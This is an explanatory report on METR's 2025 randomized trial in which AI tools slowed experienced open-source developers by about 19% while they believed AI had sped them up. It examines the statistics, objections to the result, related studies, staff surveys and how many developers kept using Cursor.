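# METR's 2025 coding trial and the developers who kept using Cursor

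## How METR measured the effect of AI tools on developers' time

In July 2025 the research nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published a randomized trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers estimated afterward that it had cut their time by 20%. METR also reports that 69% of developers kept using Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, after the study period.

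These results apply to the AI tools in use from February to June 2025. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and it thinks AI likely speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025 (METR, 2026).

### Why an AI safety group timed programmers

METR studies the most advanced AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with some independence. It aims to understand whether the companies building these agents are on track to lose control of them. METR gets most of its funding from donations and accepts none from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models.

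Programming speed matters to METR because AI research consists largely of programming. If AI tools make AI researchers much faster, better tools arrive sooner and speed the researchers up again. METR told the developers it recruited that it wanted to know when this feedback loop might start. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls tracking the acceleration "a top priority" and presents the trial's method as a promising source of early warning.

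METR already measured AI ability by giving agents software tasks to finish alone and recording how long the same tasks took human experts. AI was improving fast on that measure. But in the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (2025), METR's Joel Becker listed several things such tests leave out. The human experts start each task without knowing the project, whereas its own maintainer may finish much sooner. The tests also run in contained environments that need little coordination with other people. Becker and his METR colleague Nate Rush led the trial to measure AI's effect on work that developers would have been doing anyway.

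### Developers, tasks and tools

METR looked for participants through professional networks, online forums and the contributor lists of popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Fifty-one people filled in a first survey. METR narrowed them down to about 20 who knew their projects well and could take part, and several of those left early. It also dropped three developers, two because their projects had paused and one for widespread cheating, and left their tasks out of the results. Recruiting this way can cause a selection effect, in which results are distorted because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out.

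The 16 developers in the results were unusual among programmers. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made about 1,500 code contributions to it, and Becker puts them roughly third among their projects' contributors. The projects averaged ten years old and more than 1.1 million lines of code, and included the Haskell compiler, the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and jsdom, which reimplements much of a web browser.

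METR paid developers $150 an hour. It offered no bonus for finishing quickly because it thought a bonus might lead them to split their work into smaller pieces or lower its quality. According to Becker, METR also wanted the pay to resemble that of an ordinary job.

Each developer started by listing tasks from the project, such as bug fixes and new features. METR asked for at least ten tasks totaling 20 to 40 hours of work, and preferred tasks of two hours or less. The developer wrote down how long they expected each task to take with AI and without it. METR then assigned the task to a condition, AI-allowed or AI-disallowed, by a simulated coin flip, though an early batch of 25 tasks went through a slightly different random scheme. The developers completed 136 AI-allowed tasks and 110 AI-disallowed ones.

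Developers listed their tasks and made their forecasts before the coin flip, so nobody could put easy tasks in one condition or adjust a forecast to suit it. Every developer also worked under both conditions, so the comparison is not between strong programmers with AI and weaker ones without it. The trial measured time spent on tasks that the developers had defined in advance. Lines of code or finished contributions would have been easier to count, but AI can inflate both without more work getting done.

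On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none. On AI-disallowed tasks, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete. The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to AI, which makes the result more puzzling than if METR had required developers to use it. A developer who judged the tools perfectly could ignore them whenever they would slow the work down, so having access would never make that developer slower. Becker first suspected that something had gone wrong with the experiment.

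Developers recorded their own active working time on each task, both before they submitted the change for another contributor to review and afterwards, when they made any corrections the reviewer wanted. Time spent waiting for the review did not count. About 12% of tasks had received no review by the end of the trial, and for these METR used the average post-review time for tasks in the same condition. The developers also recorded their screens so that METR could check the times they reported. After the trial, each developer made a post hoc estimate, a single judgement of how much AI had changed their task times. The perception gap is the difference between the time they believed AI had saved and the effect METR measured.

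The developers mostly used AI in Cursor, a code editor built on Visual Studio Code, the most popular editor among programmers. Developers can carry over their settings and keyboard shortcuts from Visual Studio Code. Cursor adds a chat window, an autocomplete that proposes edits as the developer types, and an agent that can search the project, run commands and change files. It highlights the agent's changes in the code for the developer to accept or reject.

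METR gave 13 of the developers subscriptions to Cursor Pro, the paid version; the other three already had their own. Only 44% had used Cursor before, though nearly all had prompted language models. METR trained each developer in a half-hour call until they could prompt the agent, accept its changes and undo them on their own project, and later sent occasional tips. Cursor mostly ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models were among the best available in February and March 2025, when the developers did most of the work.

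### From task times to a percentage

Some tasks take ten minutes and others take a day, so a plain comparison of averages is at the mercy of which tasks happened to land in which condition. METR dealt with this by using the developers' own forecasts as a measure of difficulty. It fitted the following equation to the 246 tasks:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log(forecast without AI) + ε

T is the time a task took, and AI equals 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't. α is the baseline, δ measures how strongly actual times rise with forecast times, and ε is the unexplained variation. The coefficient of interest is β, the effect of allowing AI on a task of given difficulty. Controlling for the forecast does not bias β, because developers made their forecasts before they knew whether AI would be allowed.

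The logarithms make the effect proportional. Undoing them gives

T = exp(α) × exp(β·AI) × (forecast without AI)^δ × exp(ε)

and everything except exp(β) cancels when one divides the expected time with AI allowed by the expected time without it, provided ε behaves alike in both conditions. The percentage change in time is then

S = exp(β) − 1

S is positive when AI slows developers down and negative when it speeds them up. β is about 0.174, so exp(β) is 1.19 and S is 19%. On average, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes when AI is allowed.

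A 95% confidence interval for β extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With a standard error of about 0.079, the interval runs from 0.019 to 0.329, which the same conversion turns into slowdowns of 2% and 39%. METR reports this interval, using standard errors that allow for noise that varies across tasks. It adopted that method when it revised the paper on 25 July 2025.

The data point to a slowdown, but its size is very uncertain, and the lower end of the range is close to no effect. METR was aware of this and considered leading with the developers' misjudgement, for which the statistical evidence is stronger (METR, 2025). It kept the slowdown in the headline because it trusted the measurement and because the result was in some tension with its own earlier findings on what AI agents could do. Playing down the result would have meant assuming that its earlier views were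 right.

A simpler calculation, dividing the average time for AI-allowed tasks by the average for AI-disallowed tasks, gives a larger slowdown of 34%. Random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed condition. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the rest. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), but it still inflates the 34% figure. If actual times rose in proportion to forecasts, correcting for the gap would by itself lower the figure to about 22%. Much of the remaining difference between the two estimates may come from the logarithms, which give a few very long tasks less influence than an ordinary average does.

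METR also estimated the effect for each developer separately, and 75% of them were slower with AI allowed. These estimates are noisy because some developers did very few tasks. One contributor to Transformers, a widely used library of AI models, completed only two, one with AI allowed and one with it disallowed. Another developer completed nine tasks with AI allowed and two with it disallowed. A single hard bug could reverse either result, so the other 25% of developers were not necessarily unusually good at using AI tools.

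### Where the time went

The screen recordings give some idea of how developers spent the extra time. Labellers who knew Cursor went through 128 recordings, 143 hours of video, and marked each stretch of activity to within about ten seconds. METR then dropped recordings that showed cheating, had long broken stretches, or differed in length from the developer's reported time by more than 20%. This left 74 recordings totalling 84 hours.

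When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time on writing code and on reading or searching for information, and a larger share on writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks, and waiting took about 4%. They were also idle somewhat more often. One developer said he went on Twitter while he waited, while another never waited longer than about 20 seconds.

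The labellers took the shorter recordings first, and many developers did not record small fixes after a review, so the breakdown overrepresents short tasks and initial work. It also doesn't show which activity caused the slowdown, because any useful tool replaces some kinds of work with others. On average in this trial, AI added more time in prompting and checking than it saved in typing and searching.

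### Four causes in the setting and the tools

METR examined 21 factors that might have caused the slowdown and found that five likely contributed. One is the developers' over-optimism about AI, which may have kept them using it where it did not help. The other four concern the developers' projects and tools.

Familiarity with the project probably matters a good deal. Someone who has maintained a piece of software for five years often knows the solution on reading the bug report and only has to type it, so explaining the problem to an AI model adds work. During the second half of the trial, developers also rated, again before assignment, how well they knew each type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well and on those they could do from memory. Their comments fit this pattern. A developer new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically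 when a programmer saves a change to a project's history, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that on specialised code he maintained himself, there was "no way agent mode can do better than me."

The evidence about project size is weaker. Developers reported that the AI did worse in large, complicated code, where it sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file or made odd changes elsewhere that took time to find and remove. One said that during a big reorganisation of code, the AI introduced as many errors as it fixed. METR also notes that several earlier randomized trials found speedups on small, new projects. Those trials differed from METR's in other ways, including the programmers' experience, so the comparison is only suggestive.

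There is better data on unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes Cursor generated, excluding the three developers who had their own subscriptions. They still spent time prompting, waiting for and reading the changes they rejected, and one developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a task with AI before he discarded the results and wrote the code himself. Accepted changes also took time to check and fix. Three quarters of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, 56% often had to make major changes to it, and all of them had to modify it at least sometimes. As a possible explanation, Becker suggests that output might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept it quickly without much checking, but the trial did not measure any such threshold.

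The last of the four is knowledge that nobody has written down. Old projects contain lines of code that look redundant but exist because a user depended on them years ago. The maintainer remembers this, but the model has only the files to work from. One developer said this sort of background was very hard to supply in a prompt. Another said the AI often acted like a new contributor and did not pick the right place to make a change.

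These causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Large, old projects accumulate unwritten knowledge, long-standing maintainers hold that knowledge, and a model without it produces changes that they reject. The trial had no developers who were new to their projects and few small projects, which would have helped separate the causes. METR treats the whole analysis as suggestive, since 246 tasks are too few to test many subgroups reliably. In a blog post about the trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Rush warning readers against seizing on the one factor that resonates with them. Willison agrees but admits that he cannot resist choosing one himself, the developers' deep knowledge of their own code.

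If these causes explain the slowdown, it should shrink or reverse where they are absent. METR says its results are consistent with substantial speedups on small new projects, or for people working in code they do not know. Becker believes AI helped him in his own work, on smaller projects where he had less expertise.

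## Objections to the measured slowdown, and how they fare

These explanations depend on the slowdown being real, which critics have questioned. Critics have also questioned how far the result applies beyond METR's 16 developers.

### Sixteen developers

METR had 246 tasks but only 16 developers, and one person's tasks tend to resemble each other. If a developer underestimates every job, twenty of his tasks provide less information than twenty tasks from twenty people. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects that METR's equation treats the unexplained part of each task's time as independent of the others and assumes the same AI effect for everybody. He would report only the average and spread of task times in each condition, and he doubts that the design can support a precise estimate.

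Using a single AI effect for all developers does little harm. Because METR assigned AI at random, β estimates the average effect on log times even if AI helps some developers and hinders others. It also matters little if a developer underestimates how long all his tasks will take, since they then overrun in both conditions. METR tried giving each developer a separate baseline in the equation and got a similar slowdown. The bigger danger is that METR happened to recruit too many developers whom AI suits badly.

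Clustered standard errors allow for the possibility that errors are correlated across tasks done by the same developer. METR's main confidence interval does not use them. Citing work by the econometrician Alberto Abadie and colleagues, METR argues that clustering is not necessarily right for its trial, because it did not pick the developers at random and it assigned AI task by task. It accepts that clustering is appropriate if the 16 developers are treated as a random sample.

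Clustered intervals came out similar. METR also ran a two-stage bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 16 developers at random from the original 16, allowing repeats, then draws tasks from each of them in the same way and re-estimates the slowdown. This gave a somewhat wider interval. Even a little extra width matters because the main interval starts at 2%, and a standard error about 12% larger would bring zero inside it. METR has fairly good evidence that AI slowed these 16 developers on average, but weaker evidence that it slowed similar developers in general.

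One participant, the sole active maintainer of jsdom, wondered whether METR had been unlucky. One of his AI-allowed tasks took more than four hours when he had forecast 30 minutes, and another took four hours and 20 minutes when he had forecast one hour. But his forecasts missed in both directions and in both conditions. Without AI, he fixed one bug in six minutes instead of 20 and spent 90 minutes on a job he had expected to take an hour. He decided to trust the average over all the tasks more than his own second-guessing. The confidence interval is also meant to account for this kind of bad luck.

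A confidence interval from one trial does not cover differences between trials. A repeat with other projects or people would have a somewhat different true effect, and the size of that difference cannot be estimated from one trial. The 2026 reanalysis *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* therefore used typical amounts of variation from collections of medical and economic trials, and also tried a very broad assumption. The estimate for METR's own trial hardly changed. The probability that AI causes a slowdown on average across such trials was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. Even the narrowest range from the five models included a new trial in which AI halved task times and one in which it multiplied them by 2.4. These ranges come mostly from the borrowed variation, so they are not evidence that METR measured badly, but they are a good reason not to expect a 19%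 slowdown elsewhere.

### Learning to use Cursor

More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before the trial. Willison suspected that the slowdown was mainly due to developers still learning the tool, and he thinks AI tools are much harder to learn than most people expect. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective* took up his argument and added evidence from a survey of about 200 software engineers, in which those who had used AI tools for six months or less were more likely to think poorly of them. But many engineers who did not use the tools had tried them and given up, so the long-term users may simply be the people who liked them from the start.

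METR's data give little support to the objection that developers slowed down because they were inexperienced with Cursor, at least for the early stages of learning. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not. The slowdown also stayed about the same when METR left out each developer's earliest AI-allowed tasks, up to the first eight. The strictest version of this test is weak, though, because leaving out eight tasks per developer removes all but 29 of the 136 AI-allowed tasks and leaves seven developers with none. Among developers who used similar code editors whether or not AI was allowed, the slowdown was 24%, so an unfamiliar editor probably did not cause it either.

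The jsdom maintainer had little experience with coding agents before the trial, but he did not think this explained much of the slowdown. He found Cursor's agent easy to learn. He thought he could have got more out of it by writing standing instructions for his project or building extra tools, but that hardly seemed worth the effort for nine tasks.

The best evidence for the learning curve seemed to come from a single developer. METR grouped tasks by the developer's total hours of Cursor use, before and during the trial, and found no clear trend over the first 50 hours. Only one developer had passed 50 hours, and AI sped him up by about 25%. The Pragmatic Engineer identified him as Quentin Anthony, a PhD student who works on training language models, and put his speedup at 38%. Anthony attributed it to knowing which jobs to give the models. He used them for work they handled reliably, such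 as writing tests or understanding unfamiliar code, and limited how long he would spend on an attempt.

After the paper came out, a second developer told METR of a mistake in their survey answers. This developer had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial, and AI had slowed them down. Adding their tasks to the group of experienced Cursor users changes its result from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero. METR reported the correction in a footnote but did not change its chart, to treat every developer's answers the same way. The group has only two people, with opposite results, so it provides almost no evidence about whether long practice helps.

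In a reply that Willison quotes, Rush pointed out that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools than METR's had, so inexperience can't explain why the results differ. He also noted that heavy users may get worse at programming without AI, which would make the tools look better even if they hadn't improved. But he accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial could not test this.

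### Self-reported times and no blinding

Developers timed themselves and knew whether AI was allowed on each task. If they had recorded their time less strictly on AI-allowed tasks, METR could have found a slowdown that never happened. The screen recordings make this unlikely, because on tasks with usable recordings, METR found a similar slowdown from the length of the recordings (25%) and from the developers' own times (24%).

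The average times that METR filled in for 27 unreviewed tasks, 15 minutes with AI allowed and nine minutes without, also have little effect on the measured slowdown. To test this, METR assigned an hour to each of these tasks in one condition and zero to each in the other, then swapped the two. The slowdown was 14% with one assignment and 23% with the other.

Blinding is a harder problem, since developers know when they are using a coding assistant. Several said that being in the trial sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive. METR later asked every developer whether they had used it as normal, experimented with it or used it as much as possible. The last two groups had larger estimated slowdowns, but the difference was not clear enough to rely on. The jsdom maintainer made a game of repetitive tasks by trying to get the agent to do all the work. He enjoyed this more than writing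 similar code over and over, but did not think it was faster. Overuse could therefore account for part of the 19% slowdown, and METR lists it among the factors whose effect it could not determine.

METR also found developers using AI in three of 54 labelled recordings of tasks where it was disallowed, at least once apparently by accident. This makes the two conditions more alike, so it would normally make a measured effect smaller rather than create one.

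The slowdown would not be a loss if developers used the extra time to do more work. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast task time when AI was allowed, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16) and AI code is often wordier. One developer said he would not have gone so far in perfecting his Python tooling without AI. But developers who said AI had widened their tasks were slowed down less than those who said it had not, which is the opposite of what one would expect if extra work caused the slowdown.

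### Unusual tasks and developers

METR preferred tasks of two hours or less, which tilted the trial toward small jobs. One developer said they were his usual tasks "but sampled from the small end." The trial also left out other maintainer work, such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Some developers held tasks back themselves. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, Ruby reports withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended work on new code, where AI might have helped more.

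This filtering came before random assignment, so it favoured neither condition, but it means the 19% slowdown was measured mostly on small, well-defined work. METR is unsure whether this made the slowdown larger or smaller, because such work is easier for AI but experts also do it quickly.

The projects were unusual as well. Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, notes that nearly all the projects METR could name are libraries or compilers, where code has to meet a higher standard than in, for example, a startup's prototype. The jsdom maintainer's experience supports this. Cursor's agent kept missing conventions it could have copied from neighbouring test files, so he had to keep checking and correcting its work. When implementing one web feature, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that does not exist in the official specification. He thought the stylistic lapses would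 hardly have mattered in a new or throwaway project.

The order of the tasks is more troubling, because developers chose it after METR assigned the conditions. Recht points out that people get tired and get better with practice, so the time a task takes depends partly on when they do it. If developers did their AI-disallowed tasks first, while they were fresh, working with AI would look slower than it was. METR heard of nobody doing this but could not rule it out.

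AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks were not always spread evenly over the trial. The jsdom maintainer could use AI on seven of his first 11 tasks but on only two of his last eight. In recent years he had mainly been responding to other people's contributions, and the trial gave him a chance to write his own code again. If he sped up as he got back into it, his AI-disallowed tasks would have benefited most. This could explain the slowdown only if it happened with many developers, and nobody has shown that it did.

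Dropped tasks could cause a similar problem. Developers failed to finish seven AI-disallowed tasks and six AI-allowed ones, and deliberately gave up 24 more, 11 of them because they proved too hard. If developers gave up hard tasks more readily when they couldn't use AI, the remaining AI-disallowed tasks would be easier. Of the finished tasks, 55% were AI-allowed, which is slightly consistent with this, but chance could easily account for the imbalance (p = 0.10). METR asked about the abandoned tasks and found no sign that the ban on AI was the reason. Developers who had no unfinished tasks were slowed down by 21%, so dropped tasks probably explain little of the measured slowdown.

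The last objection is that programmers who depend on AI, who might also be the ones who use it best, might not have signed up because they didn't want to give it up for half their tasks. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment for the first trial, but one participant said afterward that he was unlikely to join another because of it. METR reports that this reluctance became a serious problem in the second trial. The first may also have missed some of the developers whom AI helped most.

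### Studies that found gains

Earlier experiments with older AI tools mostly found that AI helped programmers. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript that would pass a set of automatic tests, and found a speedup of 56%. Paradis and colleagues (2024) found a speedup of 21% in a trial at a company. Both studies measured the time taken on fixed tasks, as METR did, but the tasks were artificial and the developers did not have years of experience with the code. METR notes that AI models' training data probably included plenty of basic web servers, which could give them an unfair advantage.

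The findings of Cui and colleagues (2025) are harder to dismiss. They ran three field experiments with experienced developers doing their normal work, and found that AI raised output by 26%. But they measured output by counting pull requests, the bundles of code changes that developers submit for review. METR avoided such counts because AI can inflate them, for example if developers split one change into two, but it does not show that this happened in these experiments. Both results could also be right if AI slows some tasks but leads people to take on small jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

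The earlier gains are more likely to come from differences in tasks, developers and measures. Better tools do not explain them, because by METR's account Peng, Cui and their colleagues tested models weaker than GPT-4, and so weaker than those in METR's trial. None of the earlier trials timed experienced maintainers on real tasks fixed in advance, so they do not refute METR's result, but they make it unwise to apply that result to programmers in general.

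METR agrees, and its paper lists claims that its evidence does not support. METR does not claim that AI fails to speed up most software developers, or people in other kinds of work. It also leaves open whether better AI could soon speed up these same developers, whether they could have gained from the existing tools by using them differently, and whether people with much more AI experience would be faster. It estimates that some developers in the trial were faster with AI.

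## Why developers believed AI had saved them time

Some of the developers who felt faster may have been right, but on average they misjudged AI's effect badly. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they forecast 76 minutes with AI allowed, and after the trial they estimated 80. The measured figure was 119, a perception gap of 39 minutes, or 39 percentage points. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, the developers were off by 22 points. METR thinks this misjudgement is more likely than the 19% slowdown to occur in other settings.

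Experts who took no part in the trial overestimated AI's benefit by more than the developers did. METR asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. On average, the economics experts expected AI to cut task times by 39%, and the machine learning experts expected 38%. They had a detailed description of the trial, including the projects and how many of the developers had used AI tools before, and METR offered them more money for closer guesses. These experts never worked on the tasks, so their mistake cannot have come from how it felt to use AI during the trial. High expectations of AI were common in early 2025, and the developers' belief may have come from expectations they already held.

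### How METR asked for the estimates

The developers' forecasts for each task averaged about 85 minutes with AI and 112 without it, a saving of 24%. Long tasks count for more in this figure because METR divided one average by the other.

The post hoc estimate was cruder. In a survey at the end, developers entered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if it had made them half as fast, and 1 if it had made no difference. Someone who thought AI had cut the time by 20% had to enter 1.25. METR averaged the resulting time ratios, weighting each developer by the number of tasks completed, so a developer with 28 tasks counted 14 times as much as the Transformers contributor with two, regardless of how long the tasks were. Exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some developers were probably recalling fairly old work.

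The drop from 24% to 20% is therefore poor evidence that developers learned from experience, since the new question and the new weighting could explain it. The survey question was also about the effect of using AI, whereas the trial measured the effect of allowing it. Developers used no AI in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks with usable labelled recordings. But if AI had saved 20% whenever they used it and nothing otherwise, the saving across AI-allowed tasks would still have been about 17%, far from a 19% slowdown.

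### A wrong guess about work without AI

The developers timed themselves, so they had written records of how long their tasks took with AI. Suppose a developer logged 119 minutes on a task and believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. He must have thought the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI, when 100 would be nearer the truth. After the trial, the developers mainly misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI. Some may also have forgotten the times they logged, but METR asked only for a ratio, so it cannot tell the two mistakes apart.

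No developer did the same task twice, so none could know how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. They could have compared their AI-allowed tasks with their other tasks, but the tasks differed greatly in size and no developer had more than 28 in total. One participant later learned that METR's estimate of AI's effect on their own tasks ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup. With a range that wide, even a careful developer with all the figures could not have told whether AI was helping.

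Before they started, developers had a good idea of how long their work would take without AI, but they expected far too much of AI. METR's published averages imply that AI-disallowed tasks took roughly 100 minutes, against a forecast of 106, and that AI-allowed tasks took roughly 135 minutes, against a forecast of 87. When the AI-allowed tasks overran, developers could have concluded that AI had not helped. They could also have decided that the tasks were harder than they had looked, and kept their belief in AI.

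Their judgement was still useful for comparing one task with another. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 for AI-disallowed ones, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Developers also seem to have been able to rank their tasks by how much AI would help, while overestimating the help across the board. When METR sorted the tasks into three groups by forecast saving, the slowdown shrank as the forecast saving rose. On the tasks where developers expected AI to save at least a third of the time, they only broke even. These groups are small, however.

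### Effort, distraction and memorable successes

In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Rush what caused the perception gap. Rush replied that this was a question "our work does not fully speak to." Participants and commentators have suggested several causes, some with more evidence than others.

Goedecke thinks the most likely explanation is that coding with AI takes less mental effort. A relaxed programmer may feel that time is passing more quickly, or may get other small jobs done while the model works. One of the developers said that working with AI "felt like less effort" and another that he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, but a third noticed no difference. Looking back, the jsdom maintainer wasn't surprised that AI had slowed him down while feeling like a speedup. His notes on the tasks where AI was allowed were full of false starts, whereas on the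 others he had just sat down and coded.

METR had data to test this explanation, because it asked developers to rate from 1 to 5 how much effort each task took, but its discussion of effort draws on the interviews instead. The version of the trial data in Reinhart's (2025) *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, prepared for statistics students, also omits the ratings.

Unnoticed waiting, even together with the extra idle time, probably explains only a small part of the gap between developers' estimates and the time they actually took. In the labelled recordings, developers spent 4% of their time waiting for AI, or about five minutes of a 119-minute task. A developer who noticed none of it would still have experienced 114 minutes of work, more than the 100 it would have taken without AI. One participant wrote on the forum LessWrong about habitually opening Facebook or X while a prompt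 ran and staying there much longer than the prompt took. The participant had since found a setting that makes Cursor ring a bell when it finishes, and expected it to save a good deal of time. But this account is mostly about ordinary work, since the participant had been more conscientious during the trial. The jsdom maintainer also said that the screen recording kept him from drifting off.

No data support the idea that developers remembered AI's successes better than its failures. The closest thing to evidence is a remark by Anthony, the participant with the large measured speedup. He compared language models to a button that might fix the whole problem at once, and said that pressing it again is more enjoyable than doing the hard work. This better explains why people keep prompting than why they misremember the result. Still, developers may remember a bug that AI fixed in one attempt more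 easily than ten minutes spent correcting its code, and this could skew their answers when a survey asks for one overall number from memory. METR could have looked for this effect by asking developers to estimate the saving on each task as they finished it.

### Expected and actual savings on short tasks

Better evidence on expectations comes from outside programming. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,691 people in all. They used simple tasks that people could do in under five minutes without help, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a short thank-you message. The AI was GPT-4o, in a chat window beside the task.

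In one experiment, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and 1,001 people did them, either alone or with AI as the researchers assigned at random. The predicted and measured savings were

99.0 − 43.3 = 55.7 seconds

93.7 − 86.2 = 7.5 seconds

where each line subtracts the average time with AI from the average time without it. The predictions for unaided work were about right. Those for AI were half the actual time, the same pattern as in the METR developers' forecasts. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was itself too small to distinguish from zero, and on the easier versions of the tasks AI made people ten seconds slower. Much of the time went on writing the prompt. People did not expect nearly as much from human help: they thought a highly intelligent fellow participant would save them only about 11 seconds.

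Using AI did not correct the mistake. In another of the experiments, people first did two tasks either with AI or without it, then chose whether to use AI on two easy ones. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Some of this may be inertia, since Yu and colleagues measured the effect within minutes. But people who had worked alone chose AI about as often as a control group that had done no tasks, so using AI, rather than working alone, changed people's behaviour.

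The group's results on effort are less consistent. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of 1,237 people, found that tasks took about as long with AI as without it but felt 0.61 points easier on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. But in two of the three later experiments, where people could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort. People also made their predictions from a description of the task, so ease could have affected those predictions only through earlier experience with AI.

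Tasks this short are limited evidence about programmers. Typing a prompt takes longer than adding two numbers but is a tiny part of a two-hour bug fix, so AI probably fails to save time for different reasons in the two cases. The participants were online survey workers with little at stake, and the experiments compared group averages without recording how far off each person's own prediction was. The main comparison also concerns predictions, so it is more relevant to the METR developers' forecasts than to what they believed after weeks of work. The experiments do make it less likely that the forecasting error was peculiar to METR's 16 programmers. They also give a reason to doubt that using AI is enough to correct the error, and such a mistaken belief could keep people using a tool that slows them down.

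### Asking staff how much AI helps

The perception gap matters to METR because AI companies survey their own staff about how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic has published such surveys for several of its models, and two of the surveys had fewer than 20 respondents. In METR's trial, developers' answers implied that they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but their measured speed was about 0.84 times normal. A similar answer from a company's engineers would be poor evidence that its research was accelerating.

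This does not mean that one can correct a survey by subtracting 39 points. METR (2026) knows of only one study, its own trial, that collected estimates and experimental measurements from the same people on the same outcome. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found that positive effects were more common in people's perceptions than in objective or statistically tested results. The studies they reviewed differ in their tasks, participants and definitions of productivity, so misjudgement may not be the only reason for the difference.

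METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Tools had improved a great deal since early 2025, so the earlier slowdown does not refute this figure. But METR doubted the largest claims. Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had increased the value of their work tenfold or more. METR could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

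The survey measured speed and value separately because AI can make someone very fast at work that was hardly worth doing, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project. Depending on the question, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR is inclined to think its staff answered more accurately because they knew about the perception gap, but accepts that they may have overcorrected or may do different work.

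METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and question managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains. It expects these people to be less biased but has not tested this, and the outside experts' estimates in its first trial were further off than the developers'. Measuring speed directly is also getting harder. Some developers in the second trial worked on something else while an agent ran, and METR found that they had trouble saying how long each task had taken. Surveys are cheap and easy to run inside a company, so METR wants more of them, alongside experiments and benchmarks. It regards staff estimates alone as weak evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

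## Who kept using Cursor, and what that shows

Besides asking developers what they believed, METR checked whether they kept using Cursor. According to an appendix to its 2025 paper, 69% did so after the study period. METR takes this as a sign that they were getting significant value from Cursor, and thinks a mistaken belief about productivity is unlikely to be the only reason they continued.

The 69% figure appears in one sentence of a passage about whether developers trade speed for ease. METR lists that trade among the factors whose effect on the slowdown is unclear. It does not state how many developers the figure covers, what work they used Cursor for, or who paid for it. It also does not state how it tracked their use or for how long, so a developer who opened Cursor once in the week after the trial might count the same as one who worked in it every day for months.

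METR also doesn't say whether the developers knew by then that AI had slowed them down. They did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, and METR published the result in July, so some could have used Cursor for months before hearing about it. At the end of the trial they still thought, on average, that AI had saved them 20% of their time. The retention figure is therefore evidence that developers kept using Cursor after a trial in which AI slowed them down, but not that they kept using it after learning about the slowdown.

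### Eleven of 16, or nine of 13

The reported 69% could be 11 of 16 developers (68.75%) or 9 of 13 (69.2%). The second is plausible because METR gave Cursor subscriptions to 13 developers and collected usage data for the same 13 from Cursor's dashboard.

Both groups are small. If 11 of 16 developers continued, the 95% confidence interval for the share among similar developers is about 44% to 86%. If nine of 13 did, it is about 42% to 87%. These calculations treat the developers as a random sample, which they were not.

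METR's other totals limit who the continuing users could have been. Three quarters of the 16 developers had a measured slowdown with AI, so only four did not. If 11 continued, at least seven of them had been slower with AI. Seven of the 16 had used Cursor before the trial, so at least four of the 11 were new to it. If the figure means nine of 13, at least five continuing users had been slower and at least five were new to Cursor.

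This does not show whether developers were more likely to stop using Cursor if AI had slowed them down. METR could have compared each developer's result with their later use, but the individual results are so noisy that the comparison might not have shown much. Readers cannot make that comparison from Reinhart's copy of the trial data because it has no variable for continued use.

METR calls the retention rate "impressive" but gives nothing to compare it with, such as the share of new Cursor users who normally stay. Seven of the developers had used Cursor before the trial. If 11 of the 16 continued and all seven were among them, only four of the nine newcomers stayed.

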